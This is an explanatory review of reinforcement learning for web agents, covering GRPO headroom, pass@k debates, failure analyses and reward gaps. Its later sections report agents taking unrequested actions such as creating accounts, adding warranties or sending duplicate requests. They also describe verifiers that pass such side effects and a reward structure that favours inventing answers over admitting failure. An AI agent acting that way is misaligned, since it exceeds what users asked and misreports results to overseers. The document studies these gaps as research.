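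Gan and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the model. At the middle learning rate, the effective rank of the late layers, a measure of how many independent directions a layer's internal signals use, fell from about nine to about one. Restoring only the attention parameters to their earlier values raised success on tasks of intermediate difficulty from 11% to 37%, and restoring only the MLP parameters, the other main part of each layer, raised it to 40%. Restoring the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens, barely helped, although they had changed the most. After the collapse at the highest learning rate, restoring a single part never repaired the agent. The link between rank and success did not hold in the 8-billion-parameter model, so rank is not a dependable warning sign.

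**Where GRPO did help.** To check that their training code could work at all, Gan and colleagues changed only the tasks. From all 119 MiniWoB tasks they chose ten with positive headroom, where the supervised agent did better when it sampled its actions at random than when it decoded greedily. They list four of the ten:

| Task | Greedy success | Sampled success | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a line | 0% | 58% | 58 points |
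| Count the sides of a shape | 0% | 33% | 33 points |
| Click through a menu | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Fill in an autocomplete field | 20% | 46% | 26 points |

On the ten tasks, the best run raised greedy success from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points (interval 8 to 40). Five of six runs improved. The sixth fell to 14%, but another run with the same learning rate and a different seed rose to 38%, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a setting works.

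Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps only where headroom is positive. On the original 11 tasks, greedy decoding succeeded 49% of the time and sampling only 32% to 38%. They suggest that developers measure the gap between greedy and sampled success before training.

The suggestion is a useful quick check, but not a strict rule. Suppose an agent's greedy attempts solve three of five versions of a task, while sampling solves each of those three half the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Greedy success is 60% and sampled success is 34%, so headroom is negative. But the samples still include successes on the two versions that greedy decoding fails, and GRPO can reinforce them.

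The 22-point gain may also involve less learning than it seems. On the four listed tasks, the supervised agent averaged 10% with greedy decoding and 47% with sampling. The trained agent scored 42% with greedy decoding on all ten tasks, which may be no higher than the supervised agent would score on them with sampling. If so, a developer could have got most of the gain by turning on sampling for the supervised agent.

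In a small, separate distillation pilot on five tasks, expert supervision raised the untrained model's success rate from 50% to 80% (from 15 to 24 of 30 episodes). GRPO added nothing, whichever model it started from. Gan and colleagues therefore advise developers of competent agents to spend their budget on better supervision.

The main experiment gives that advice less support. On its 11 tasks, the model without supervised training apparently scored 50.9%, slightly above the supervised agent's 49.1%. Supervision had added nothing on those tasks either, so the pilot's 30 points may reflect its five tasks or better demonstrations. Gan and colleagues' description of the 11 tasks as largely mastered is also a stretch, since the agent failed half of the episodes.

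### Why live websites gave larger gains

The null result comes from one simple benchmark, one family of small models and mostly text observations. Gan and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with screenshots that had numbered marks. The supervised agent scored 63.6%, and the best gains were 7.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 9.1 at 8 billion, both small enough to be due to chance. With 55 episodes, the experiment could miss a gain of several points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the 16.4 points that reinforcement learning added in *OpenWebRL*.

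Headroom may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues sampled actions in their official tests because MolmoWeb's developers had found that sampling works better than greedy decoding for web agents. Live websites may therefore offer the positive headroom that Gan and colleagues had to search for on MiniWoB. Training also improved Yang and colleagues' agent in separate tests with greedy decoding, so the choice of decoding method can't explain all of the gain.

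The amount and variety of training also differed. Yang and colleagues trained for 140 iterations at a learning rate of 0.000001 on 2,200 tasks, many of which their agent solved some of the time. Gan and colleagues used rates at least three times as high, and the setting they repeated ran for 15 rounds. Their safe rates barely changed the agent in that time, but their grid doesn't rule out that a longer run at a low rate would have helped.

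### Does training add ability or sharpen what is there?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably (called "sharpening"). The usual test compares pass@k, the chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts, at large k before and after training. If training only sharpens, the trained model leads on a single attempt and the untrained model catches up as k grows.

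*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues, mainly from mathematics and programming, that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has. It found that the trained models' reasoning was already within what the models could sample before reinforcement learning, and that the range of problems they could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, by contrast, could introduce reasoning patterns that the student model lacked.

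In *What Broke & Why*, training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points and its score with 4 to 16 attempts by about 4.8, but its score with 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The guide concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. The evidence for the fall is thin, though, because those percentages would match a drop from 20 to 19 solved problems out of 30.

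The opposite case comes from agents that use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 200 questions, once by imitating expert solutions and once with GRPO. They gave the untrained agent and both trained versions 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The untrained agent solved 77 questions at least once, the agent trained by imitation 73 and the GRPO agent 81.

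GRPO gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the GRPO agent gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can be noise. There is stronger evidence of a difference between GRPO and imitation. After both agents trained on the same 200 questions, the GRPO agent solved nine sequential questions that the imitating agent never solved, while the imitating agent solved one that the GRPO agent never solved.

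*KARL* (2026), on search agents trained with reinforcement learning, reports gains at every number of attempts. After a round of training, the model could solve some questions that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. But a model that solves a question 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, so the untrained model may already have been able to solve many of these questions. The questions also came from the training set, so it is unclear whether the agent learned a method or the answers.

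The disagreement depends partly on what "can solve" means. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could produce any solution given unlimited attempts and no cut-off on unlikely tokens. A limit on ability therefore only makes sense for a given number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues found that GRPO had shifted their agent towards strategies it already used, mainly improving how it combined what it found, yet they describe the result as an expansion. Both descriptions fit if the agent got better at questions it used to solve less than once in 64 attempts. For a user, a success rate that rises from 0.1% to 30% is a new ability, whatever its origin.

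For visual web agents, pass@k results so far suggest that training expands the set of tasks an agent can solve, but the tests stop at eight attempts. On DeepShop, the lead of Kar and colleagues' trained 8-billion-parameter model over the untrained one grew from 10.1 points with one attempt to 16.7 with eight. On WebTailBench, it grew from 11.7 to 19.8 points. If training had only made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve fairly often, the lead should have started to shrink by eight attempts, so some tasks that the agent could rarely solve must have become solvable.

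But that model had also trained on a stronger model's demonstrations, which may have supplied the new behaviour. Yang and colleagues separated the two stages and found that reinforcement learning raised success at every number of attempts they tested, but they tested no more than four. In *What Broke & Why*, the untrained model overtook the trained one only somewhere between 16 and 64 attempts.

Together, the results suggest that training on websites makes rare successes common. Yang and colleagues' observation that the agent's reasoning patterns were there from the start is consistent with this. It is unknown whether a web agent has ever learned a skill that its untrained version could not produce in hundreds of attempts.

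### What still goes wrong after training

The table gives the full breakdown of the 100 failed attempts that Yang and colleagues examined, which came from several versions of their agent.

| Cause | Failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Access or environment | 51 | A page doesn't load, or a CAPTCHA stops an agent that was on the right track |
| Reasoning or knowledge | 27 | The agent finds a product with the right price and colour but the wrong size |
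| Seeing and clicking | 13 | The agent clicks a neighbouring element or doesn't notice that a filter never took effect |
| Task or judge | 9 | The request is ambiguous, or the judge rejects a correct result |

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to recognise a blocked site sooner and look elsewhere, but not to open the site. The longer passages about blocked pages suggest that the agent did learn to recognise blocks sooner and look elsewhere.

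A task reward gives an agent little information for correcting failures of reasoning or knowledge. An attempt that meets four of five conditions scores 0, the same as one that meets none, so the agent gets no signal that it was close. The agent learns to check the fifth condition only if other attempts at the same task happen to check it and succeed.

The clicking errors were more common when the agent issued several commands before looking at the page again, which meant it found out late that the first one had missed. Yang and colleagues did not publish a similar breakdown for the agent before training, so it is unclear which kinds of failure reinforcement learning reduced.

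*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compared six web agents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, using automatic measures of what happened during each attempt. These measures showed differences between agents that their success rates did not, and the differences grew as tasks required more exploration.

### What a final reward leaves out

A task reward depends on whether the agent succeeded, not on how. Two agents might both put the right sofa in the basket, but one might also add a warranty. If the judge checks only for the sofa, both get a reward of 1, and REINFORCE strengthens the actions of both, including adding the warranty.

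On average, training doesn't change how often an agent takes an extra action if that action has no effect on success, but makes it more common if it helps. Suppose an agent creates an account on a shop's site in 20% of its attempts to find a price. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time because the site shows more to members, and the others succeed 40% of the time. The average gradient on the logit for creating an account is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.032, so the agent learns to create accounts more often, even though nobody asked it to.

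Programs that check the outcome can have the same gap. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct solutions to tasks in simulated apps and business software and added an unrequested change to each. One AppWorld task is to ask coworkers through a payment app for their share of a dinner. The verifier still passed a solution that sent one request twice. Three published reinforcement learning methods train on a set that includes this task, and all three would give the solution with the duplicate request full reward.

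In WorkArena, a browser-based benchmark, the grader passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field when it checked only once, after submission. Neither benchmark's grader accepted a result that was actually wrong when Abrich left out requested work or entered a wrong value. In AppWorld, counting new records was enough to reject the duplicates without rejecting any correct solution. Abrich wrote the changes by hand after reading the graders' code, so the results show that the graders can miss unrequested changes, but not how often agents make them.

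*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) counts real side effects. Its automatic checks also looked only for the requested result, so a later review of the attempts counted changes on tasks that only asked for information, where any change is unrequested. An agent working through a command line made such changes on 9 of 465 tasks (1.9%), and an agent calling ready-made tools did so on 2 of 466 (0.4%). These rates are low, but reading tasks give an agent few reasons to change anything. Tasks that involve buying, booking or editing should carry more risk.

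Neither of these was a visual web agent, and no published study appears to measure a web agent's side effects before and after reinforcement learning. Many *WebGym* tasks only require finding information, so training on them probably gave the agent little practice in avoiding unwanted changes.

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong, so a rubric written before an attempt can miss mistakes. Rosset and colleagues have their judge check the finished attempt separately for unrequested actions, such as adding extra items to a cart or enrolling in a service. If such an action has real consequences, the judge nearly always marks the outcome as a failure and lowers a separate conduct score according to how serious the action is. A trainer could use this verdict as the reward, but that would add another judgement that may be wrong.

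The reward also gives an agent no incentive to admit failure. In *OpenWebRL*, an agent scores 0 whether it reports that it could not find a price or invents one and gets caught. If the judge accepts one invented price in twenty, inventing prices scores 0.05 on average, more than admitting failure does. The judge in *WebGym* removes much of this advantage by requiring every claim to appear in a screenshot. Yang and colleagues' judge is more lenient, since its instructions let it accept information that is missing from the screenshots but consistent with them and the record of actions.

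Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors over many steps matter most when an agent makes purchases or submits forms. They recommend that deployers restrict the sites their agent can visit or have a person confirm its actions.
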